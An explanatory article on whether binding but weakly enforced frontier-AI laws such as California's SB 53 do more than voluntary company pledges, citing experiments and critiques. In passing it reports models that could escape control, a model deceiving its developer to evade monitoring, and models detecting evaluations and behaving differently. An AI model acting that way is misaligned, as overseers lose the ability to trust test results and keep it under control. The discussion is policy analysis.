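# Binding but weakly enforced AI oversight compared with voluntary commitments

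## What makes AI oversight binding, voluntary or weakly enforced

AI oversight is the means by which people outside an AI company learn what risks its systems pose and influence how the company handles them. Since 2023, governments have pursued oversight by inviting companies to make public promises and by passing laws. Most of this effort concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks with almost no human direction, or escape their developers' control.

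Voluntary commitments came before the laws. Seven US companies made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, and a larger, international group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. Congress has passed no comparable law, so several US states have acted. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine of these laws, bills and pledges. It found that the heaviest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. A law may add little if it largely repeats what companies had already promised and the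 penalties for breaking it are small.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal obligation to make or keep. A binding duty is an obligation set by law, and breaching it is unlawful even if no one acts on the breach, just as a speed limit still applies on a road with no police or cameras. A binding duty is weakly enforced when a breach is unlikely to be discovered, unlikely to be punished, or likely to bring only a light punishment compared with the gain.

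### Degrees of legal force

Whether a rule binds sounds like a yes-or-no matter. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, treat it as a matter of degree. Their subject was international agreements, but they took the statutes of developed national legal systems as their model of strong law, and the scheme carries over to AI without much strain. It has three dimensions:

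- Obligation is the extent to which a rule has legal force over an actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct under the general rules and procedures of the law.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, hold authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules.

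Each dimension can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives outside bodies almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it had no legal force. Each dimension also has many intermediate levels. A treaty may bind states only to "endeavor" to do something, or only after they have considered their own circumstances. An outside body may have the power to issue binding decisions or only to host negotiations.

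Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the definition, because if a rule counted as law only when people obeyed it, nobody could study whether legal force makes people obey. They also left out stringency, since a non-binding declaration and a treaty can have identical content. They acknowledge that theory and evidence have not settled whether a binding form changes behaviour much without a strong third party to back it, but they think the care states take in wording their agreements suggests that states believe it does.

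A vague rule can be stricter in effect than a precise one. In an example from the same article, a sign saying "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers would have gone 50 anyway and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. More often, though, a vague rule leaves room for self-serving interpretation, especially when the people subject to it interpret it themselves. Courts and agencies can make a vague standard more precise over time, but it stays vague where they are absent or inactive.

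The Seoul commitments are fairly specific in parts, but they impose no legal obligation and delegate no authority. SB 53 ranks high on obligation. It is precise about reporting deadlines and which companies it covers, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Its delegation is moderate because courts can apply the law, but no California agency can dictate what a company's safety plan should contain. New York delegates slightly more by giving a new state office the power to make regulations. In the EU, the European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines itself.

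### Why enforcement can be weak

Some breaches are hard to detect. The California, New York and Illinois laws require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, including unreleased ones. The developers carry out the assessments and write the summaries themselves. California and New York also exempt these reports from public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot check them against other sources. If a developer skipped a safety step on an internal model, probably no one outside the company would find out unless an employee reported it.

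A regulator may also lack the staff or expertise to judge what it receives. California sends reports of AI incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that the state will have to strengthen the network of people and institutions able to evaluate AI systems. Illinois will require audits, but *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) expects few private firms to qualify to carry them out, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

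The maximum penalty for a first violation is also small relative to company revenue. Under the three state laws, only a company with annual revenue above $500 million can incur the main civil penalties, so a $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that could have to pay it. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws allowed larger penalties. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. These maximums apply per violation, and SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a long-running breach could cost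 a company more than $1 million.

Finally, officials may choose not to punish a breach even when they know about it and have the power to act. When South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, the government announced that it would not impose the law's fines, which reach 30 million won (about $20,000), for at least a year. In the American states, a single elected official, the attorney general, decides whether to act, and the federal government has given the states some reason for caution. CSIS describes a December 2025 presidential order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

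A late start date differs from weak enforcement, because no company can breach a duty before it begins. Illinois's disclosure requirement and its ban on false statements apply from January 2027, but most of the act's other duties begin in 2028.

### The main instruments in late 2026

The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A safety framework is a document in which the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

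| Instrument | Companies in scope | Main content | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Seven US companies at first, 16 by mid-2024 | Testing before release, protection of model weights, sharing of risk information, public reports on what models can do, ways to mark AI-made content | Nobody with legal authority | None | July 2023 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies from several countries | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, hold back a model whose risks stay above them | Nobody with legal authority | None | May 2024, with frameworks due by February 2025 |
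| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, make no materially false statements about risk | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
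| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Independent auditor; state emergency agency; attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; January 1, 2028 for most other duties |
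| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk mitigation, security and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

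Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to every company in scope. A company that follows the Code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while one that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. The EU's maximum fine also rises with company size, unlike the American maximums, and is €300 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

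New York's law differs from California's mainly in who administers and enforces it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office to administer the law and requires large developers to fund the office in proportionate shares. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that the office can add reporting requirements by regulation and can itself charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026.

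Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to judge whether it has "substantially complied" with the act. The developer pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the state and the public see a redacted report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving it. The ban on false statements and the disclosure requirement start in 2027, according to the National Law Review's timetable.

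The US federal government has so far used only voluntary arrangements. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a process for companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models before release. The following month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would make frameworks and independent audits compulsory nationwide.

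### How SB 53 turns a company's own document into a legal duty

The California statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. In the act's findings, legislators observed that the major developers already published such frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislators therefore made the frameworks compulsory and legally binding rather than writing technical safety rules.

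The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company applies when a model reaches them, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The company decides most other points. It chooses its own thresholds, though it must describe how it sets them. It must also describe its approach to outside evaluators, which Latham & Watkins read as requiring a statement of company policy but not an audit.

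If a company's framework says that it will release no new model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company violates SB 53 if it skips the test to meet a launch date. Before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, the company would have broken only a promise, and could have faced public criticism and perhaps a lawsuit under general law such as consumer protection. How much the duty demands depends on the company's own wording, so the same launch would probably have breached nothing if the framework had said only that the company would consider outside testing where appropriate.

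The company can also change its framework without government approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. A developer can therefore lawfully withdraw a promise it finds inconvenient if it does so publicly and gives a reason, but it may not ignore a promise that is still on its website.

Besides the duty to follow the framework, the law imposes a duty of honesty. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The two duties reinforce each other because a large developer must publish a report with each new model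 that summarises, among other things, the steps it took to fulfil the framework. A company that had skipped a step would have to admit it in the report, leave the report incomplete or risk making a false statement.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

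A breach by a large developer can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, so customers, competitors and accident victims cannot seek it under the act. Smaller frontier developers are also legally bound to publish basic reports on new models, report critical incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that breach these duties.

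Employees have a narrower right. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that they can sue the company themselves if it retaliates. Contractors lost this protection when legislators amended the bill.

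Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this design under the name "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies some power to check their claims. On this view, SB 53 is a first step that mainly produces evidence for later policy. There is disagreement about whether the checks are strong enough to justify trusting the companies.

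### Three positions

People who accept everything above about what these instruments contain still disagree about what they are worth.

Some argue that a binding rule is better than a voluntary commitment even when officials rarely enforce it, because it covers companies that would not have volunteered and makes it illegal for companies to break their commitments.

Others hold that a weakly enforced law adds little to what companies already do, and can do harm by reassuring the public and taking the place of a stronger law.

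Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that these can keep pace with the technology better than statutes can, and that companies will honor them as long as they believe breaking them would lead to a stricter law.

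## The case that a binding duty helps even when it is rarely enforced

The case for a weakly enforced law starts by comparing it with the pledge that would otherwise take its place. The law can do better than a pledge without deterring every breach, as long as it changes what some companies, employees or officials do. Supporters think it can do this in several ways that don't require fines.

California's version of the argument comes from a working group that Governor Newsom convened in September 2024, after he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, proposed a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any bill. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*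 presented his bill, SB 53, as a way to put that approach into law. Wiener argued that it would codify commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and so create a "level playing field" and more accountability.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, including Cuéllar (now at Anthropic), argue that the evidence SB 53 produces can ease a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act too early or may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Their argument relies on public bodies checking what companies say, so they are defending a light law rather than an unenforced one. Legal scholars such as Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams make the bolder claim that a rule can change conduct with little or no punishment behind it.

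### How a duty could work without a fine

A law applies even to companies that never promised anything, so it can raise coverage, the share of the relevant risk that comes from developers to whom a rule applies. This matters only if some of the risk comes from developers who stayed out of the pledges, California's courts have jurisdiction over them, and the law leads them to do something new. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a reluctant company can publish a thin safety framework that satisfies the statute but removes very little risk.

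A company also can't end a statutory duty with a blog post, as it can a voluntary commitment. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework, but the developer must still have one, cover the required topics and follow whichever version is in force. The advantage over a pledge therefore depends on how much the statute itself requires, and on the statute staying in force. In mid-2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, as Senator Scott Wiener noted.

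A binding duty can strengthen the position of people inside a company who want to comply. Suppose a safety team asks to delay a launch by two weeks to finish a test the company promised in its framework. Under a voluntary pledge, the team can argue that the company will look bad if the omission comes out. Under SB 53, it can argue that the launch would be unlawful, and the company's lawyers may have to agree. This helps only if the team and the lawyers hear of the decision in time, the framework is definite enough for them to call the omission a breach, and managers treat a legal prohibition as more than another cost to weigh against revenue.

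If the managers launch anyway, an employee has a legal violation to report and an official to report it to. Under a pledge, the same employee could complain only that the company had broken its promise. This mechanism works only if someone outside the group responsible for the breach can see it, recognises it as a breach and trusts the law to protect them from retaliation. If only three people know that the company skipped a test, and all three wanted to skip it, the attorney general will probably never hear about it.

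SB 53's ban on false statements also lets the attorney general act against a misleading safety claim without relying on general consumer-protection law. But a claim must be specific before anyone can prove it false. An investigator can check "we completed the biological-weapons test before release" against the company's records, but not "we take biological risk very seriously." The ban is therefore useful only if companies keep making specific claims, and cautious lawyers may prefer vaguer ones. SB 53 limits the move to vaguer claims by requiring a report with each new model.

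Finally, a law may let competitors expect similar conduct from each other. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend a month on safety tests. If each would rather test when the other does, but skip the tests when the other skips them, they face what economists call a coordination problem, and each will act on what it expects the other to do. A law can help by giving each developer a reason to expect that the other will test. But if each developer gains by skipping the tests whatever the other does, they face a free-rider problem, and knowing that the other will test doesn't change that. The "level playing field" argument therefore works without penalties only if developers are closer to the first situation and can believe that their rivals comply.

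### The expressive theory of law

The expressive theory of law holds that a legal rule can change behaviour by signalling what is expected, independently of any sanction. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, distinguishes several versions. In one, which she associates with Sunstein and others, a law changes what people value. For example, once voting is a legal duty, some citizens come to see it as something they ought to do. A law may also embolden people to criticise those who break it.

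McAdams puts more weight on beliefs about other people. A law can change what people think others will approve of, or give them a common point to coordinate around. Most drivers would keep to the legally assigned side of the road even without police, because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. In work with Dharmapala, McAdams adds that a law can convey information. For example, people may infer from a smoking ban that smoke is more dangerous than they had thought.

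Economists of law agree that penalties do not explain all obedience, according to Rasmusen (2015) in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of books by McAdams and the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The dispute is over how much a rule can do by itself. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) models how a new law can fail to have an expressive effect when it conflicts with entrenched social norms. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that much of a law's message depends on how officials enforce it. If an attorney general ignored an open breach of SB 53, developers might conclude that the state didn't much care about the rule.

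### Experiments with weak sanctions

In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (2006), Tyran and Feld tested whether people obey a rule when they would gain more by breaking it. Their working paper, *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), gives the full design. They put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen into anonymous groups of three and gave each student 20 points. Students could keep their points or put them into a common fund, which gave each group member half a point for every point in it. If all three gave everything, each finished with 30 points. But a student who gave 20 points got only 10 of them back, so each student earned more by giving nothing, whatever the others did.

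The rule required students to give all 20 points, and anyone who gave less was always fined. Keeping everything gained a student 10 points, so a severe fine of 14 points made obedience worthwhile, but a mild fine of 4 points did not. The experimenters imposed the rule on 42 students and had the other 60 vote on it in their groups. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the maximum.

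| Fine | Experimenters imposed the rule | Group voted for the rule | Group voted against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – | – |
| Mild (4 points) | 38 | 64 | 22 |
| Severe (14 points) | 93 | 96 | 15 |

The difference between 30 and 38 percent was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the imposed mild rule worked. Members of groups that had voted for the same rule gave almost three times as much as members of groups that had rejected it.

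To check whether the rule's supporters were simply more cooperative students who would have given more anyway, Tyran and Feld compared students who had voted the same way but belonged to groups with different results. Supporters of the mild rule gave 62 percent if it passed and 17 percent if it failed, and opponents gave 68 and 23 percent. The vote changed what students expected of each other. They expected the other two members to give about 25 percent if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95 percent if both had. Students who expected more from others also tended to give more themselves, a pattern called conditional cooperation.

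No frontier developer voted on SB 53, although several had publicly committed to much of what it requires. Tyran and Feld conclude that lawmaking can activate norms that a community already holds, but find no support for the idea that it can easily create new ones. If the same is true of companies, the expressive effect of SB 53 should be stronger among developers that had made pledges than among those that had not. That would weaken the argument about coverage, because the law is supposed to add the developers without pledges.

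Tyran and Feld also caution against concluding that mild laws are useless when imposed. Such laws may still help with coordination problems, and the experiment used neutral wording, such as "deduction" instead of "punishment", that left out the moral language of real laws.

Galbiati and Vertova tested the effect of a stated duty separately from the financial incentives behind it. In a one-shot experiment, *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (2007), they divided 108 students at the University of Siena into groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens. The required minimum contribution was 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. Each student had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked, with a penalty of 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and an equal reward for every token above it. On average, these incentives were worth 0.1 tokens for each token contributed. The contributor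 also got 0.3 tokens back from the common fund, so giving a token still cost 0.6 tokens.

Students gave 8.30 tokens on average with no required minimum, 9.36 with a minimum of 4 and 15.05 with a minimum of 16, although the incentive to give another token was the same each time. They expected more from the rest of their group under the highest minimum, and they also gave more for any given contribution by the others. The duty therefore seems to have increased their own willingness to give as well as their expectations of others.

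These results are more encouraging for weak enforcement than Tyran and Feld's, because the rule was imposed and checks were rare. But the minimum of 4 tokens had no significant effect on what students gave, and students without a minimum were already giving about 8. SB 53 could have the same problem, because a duty to follow its own framework requires little new of a developer that already followed it.

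The effect may also fade. *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008) found that stated duties changed how quickly cooperation declined but could not sustain it. An unexpected increase in the minimum contribution revived contributions only temporarily. In later experiments, *How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) found that duties had a sizeable effect even without incentives, and strongly sustained cooperation when weak incentives backed them. Weak enforcement may therefore increase cooperation by more than its monetary value suggests.

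### Swiss voters and the one-franc fine

Real laws can be studied over longer periods than laboratory games. In 1951, five Swiss cantons fined citizens for not voting, usually one franc, less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine, at different times. In *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, the published version of her 2004 paper, Funk (2007) compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across all the cantons from 1951 to 1999, allowing for lasting differences between cantons and for nationwide trends.

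In the 2004 version of Funk's study, abolishing the duty to vote lowered turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. Avoiding a one-franc fine is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, because postal voting saved citizens much more in time and effort, yet introducing it had no significant effect on turnout. Funk therefore attributes the fall mainly to a change in how people saw voting.

The results varied widely between cantons, and Funk's finding rests heavily on Aargau. The estimated effect was 16 to 18 points there, where turnout had been about 80 percent, and close to zero in Zurich. Zurich had earlier raised its fine from 1 franc to 10, and Funk cautiously suggests that some citizens may have begun to treat the fine as the price of staying at home. In St. Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before abolition. When Funk allowed for a separate trend in each canton, only Aargau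 still showed a large effect, although four legal changes provide little data for such a demanding test.

Some newer support comes from India. The University of Georgia news release *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* describes a study of a 2015 law in the state of Karnataka that made voting compulsory without any penalty. The study found that turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. This case avoids two weaknesses in the Swiss evidence because the law carried no fine and introduced a duty rather than removing one.

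The Swiss duty to vote was weakly enforced only in that the fine was tiny. Officials usually collected it through a yearly bill or added it to people's taxes, and Funk acknowledges that this reminded citizens of the duty and showed the collectors who had not voted. The Swiss evidence is therefore more relevant to duties whose breach is public, such as publishing a framework, than to duties a company carries out in private, such as testing an unreleased model.

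### From individuals to companies

The people in these studies had little to gain by breaking the rules. A student in St. Gallen who kept everything under the mild rule came out 6 points ahead after the fine, or about $2.70. A Swiss citizen who didn't vote saved a trip to the polling station. A frontier developer that skips a test might release a model weeks earlier, and the extra revenue could far exceed the $1 million maximum penalty. Many people will give up a few dollars to follow a rule, but we can't infer from this whether a company will give up millions.

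Companies also lack some of the motives that the expressive theory relies on. A citizen who ignores a civic duty may feel guilty or lose the respect of neighbours. A company may care about its reputation, but it feels no guilt and can hire lawyers to find the least costly reading of a rule. *Laws and Norms*, an experiment on liability for harm, comes somewhat closer to a developer's position because participants could benefit themselves by imposing losses on strangers. It tested both strong and weak enforcement and found that liability rules strengthened pro-social behaviour, although the participants were individuals in an experiment rather than companies.

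Defenders of weakly enforced laws can reply that companies act through individuals. An engineer decides whether to run a test, a lawyer approves the launch, and a manager signs the report. Most of them would receive only a small part of the profit from a breach, so their stakes may resemble the students' more than the company's do. They may also care about obeying the law, keeping their professional standing or not signing a false statement. A serious breach usually needs several people to cooperate, so one refusal may stop it.

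This reply is convincing for routine duties such as publishing frameworks, filing incident reports and keeping unredacted documents, because companies assign them to staff who are paid to comply and gain almost nothing from a breach. It is less convincing for a decision to release a model before a promised test is complete. Senior executives make that decision, and their own wealth and position may depend on the launch. They can overrule staff who object, or avoid telling them. If the executives have publicly loosened the framework beforehand, the engineers and lawyers who help launch the model without the test will be following the law.

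## The case that a weakly enforced law adds little or does harm

SB 53 lets developers write and loosen their own frameworks. Some critics of weakly enforced laws conclude from this that such a law adds little, because companies do what they would have done under their pledges and also file some documents. Others conclude that it leaves the public worse off than pledges alone would.

To show that a law adds little, a critic needs evidence that conduct stayed the same, for example, that developers ran the same tests and delayed the same launches. To show harm, a critic needs evidence that something got worse. Investors might trust careless developers more, careful developers might fall behind careless ones, or managers who once felt bound by a promise might start treating a breach as an expense. Companies might also promise less, and a weak law might take the place of a stronger one. Evidence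 that a law produced only paperwork doesn't establish harm unless the paperwork is costly or misleads people.

### Critics on both sides of SB 53

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI law, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* in late 2025. Its main objection is that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from a news report, a whistleblower's tip or the attorney general's own suspicions, so ARI sees a risk that the state will act only in fairly egregious cases.

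ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A developer could publish a framework stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the developer found a serious risk in a model already in use, the law would require it to reduce that risk only if it had promised to in its framework.

Even so, ARI calls SB 53 a good first step. It objects to using the same design nationwide, partly because Congress would struggle to update the law as the technology changed. Its critique therefore supports the claim that SB 53 does too little, but isn't evidence that California would be better off with pledges alone.

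Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, reached a similar conclusion. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a policy analyst who argued on the group's behalf that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and would still fail to ensure safety. ARI wants the government to fill this gap with outside audits and safety standards, while Chamber of Progress saw it as a reason to reject the bill. Both wrote before the law took effect, so they were predicting how developers would respond.

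### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting offices, policies and documents that satisfy a law on paper while changing little in practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, describes a process with roughly four steps:

1. A law imposes a broad duty, such as not discriminating, without specifying what an employer must do to meet it.
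2. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret the duty for employers and recommend visible measures, such as anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures.
3. Employers copy these measures from each other until they become normal, and managers adapt them to business aims.
4. Courts begin to accept the measures as evidence of compliance without examining closely whether they work.

The employers end up helping to write the standard that courts apply to them. The same could happen under SB 53, which requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the large developers all settled on modest tests, each could cite the others' tests as best practice. A developer could also have a safety committee that reviews every launch but has never delayed one.

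Corporate law offers a parallel. In several fields, American law reduces a company's liability if the company can show that it has "effective" internal compliance structures, such as conduct codes. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argues that little evidence supports the assumption that these structures reduce misconduct. Companies can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective programme, and courts have trouble telling whether a programme works, particularly after the event. Krawiec accepts that most managers want to prevent violations, but a company that profits from violations can adopt the same structures.

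Unlike these laws, SB 53 does not reduce a company's liability if it has a good framework. Krawiec's argument applies more directly to the EU, where a company can cite its adherence to the Code of Practice as evidence of compliance.

There is some early evidence of how people who publish AI models respond to the EU's AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They collected more than four million descriptive pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, and found only about 1,500 items that mentioned the act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible for it rather than how anyone had complied, and they sometimes assigned that responsibility to the model's users.

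This is consistent with symbolic compliance, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Most publishers on Hugging Face are much smaller, and many have few or no duties under the act. A publisher can also comply without naming the act. The search covered repositories created up to September 2, 2026, only a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

The best reply to this argument is that pledges invite symbolic compliance too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that a company can claim to take part while implementing none of the government's recommendations, only some of them, or all of them in ways outsiders can't verify. A company under a weak law can do the same, but it has to produce documents that may later be used against it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* argues that the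 yearly framework reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports create continuing oversight, which a one-time promise does not.

The value of the documents depends on what officials do with them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns that compliance may become mere documentation if regulators ignore whether companies have the organisational capacity to do the work they document. A company with no staff able to run a difficult safety test can still describe its approach to testing. Such symbolic compliance can explain why a law adds little, but critics need a further argument, about what people believe or the burdens the law imposes, to show that the law is worse than a pledge.

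### False assurance

One argument is that a weakly enforced law gives false assurance. People outside a developer can't easily judge how safe its models are, so they may take legal compliance as a sign of safety. But under a law that mainly requires documents, careful and careless developers can both look compliant. If customers and investors then stop asking questions, a careless developer loses less business than it would have without the law. Krawiec argues more generally that a company can appear legitimate and escape some of the market's punishment for misconduct by imitating an effective compliance programme.

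Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 against ten principles and concluded that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance. It gave the law the second-lowest of four ratings on accountability, partly because no independent auditor has to check the developer's claims. People might therefore misread the law and take a published framework as a safety certificate, when they are relying on the developer's word.

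An honest report can also create false assurance. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A developer might therefore truthfully report that a model passed a test, even though the model would act differently in ordinary use. Rost argues that disclosure works when the problem is a trade secret, because outsiders can judge the system once they have the missing information, but works less well when nobody can evaluate the system reliably even with full access. He bases this on his own ratings of six oversight arrangements and offers it as a hypothesis for others to test.

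Pledges can mislead people in the same way. When the White House announced the first AI commitments in 2023, it said they emphasized "safety, security, and trust" and were a critical step toward responsible AI. People may have found this reassuring even though no official had authority to check whether the companies kept their word. Rost describes voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs he studied.

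SB 53's ban on false statements offers some protection that a pledge doesn't, but it doesn't stop readers from assuming that California has inspected the model. A law may well attract more unearned trust than a pledge, because people often expect the state to check that its laws are followed. To show that SB 53 does harm in this way, critics would need evidence that it raised trust in developers more than it improved their conduct.

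### The burden on scrupulous firms

Suppose two developers promise in their frameworks to have an outside laboratory test each model before release. One pays for the test and waits three weeks for the results. The other skips it, expecting that nobody will find out, and wins customers by launching first. A rule that only the honest developer follows therefore puts that developer at a disadvantage.

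Some companies can avoid an AI law's requirements without breaking it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct in the grey area between avoiding a rule and evading it. It sorts possible responses to the EU's AI Act into three groups: staying outside the act's scope, qualifying for an exemption, and fitting into a category with lighter duties. Similarly, a developer that stops training just below 10^26 operations has no duties under California's SB 53, even if its model is as dangerous as one trained with slightly more.

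Business groups made a version of this argument against SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that the bill would burden responsible developers while missing small, malicious models. They added that a paperwork error could cost a company $1 million, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. But the penalty depends on severity, so an honest filing mistake should cost much less.

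Routine reporting also takes time. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, mostly praises SB 53 but warns that its reports could become "bureaucratic sludge". Summaries of internal risk assessments, for example, are normally due every quarter even if nothing has changed. OpenAI went further, warning that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to Albergotti. CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that began as a seemingly simple requirement and led to long court battles over construction. The comparison is loose because private opponents of a building project can sue under CEQA, while only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty.

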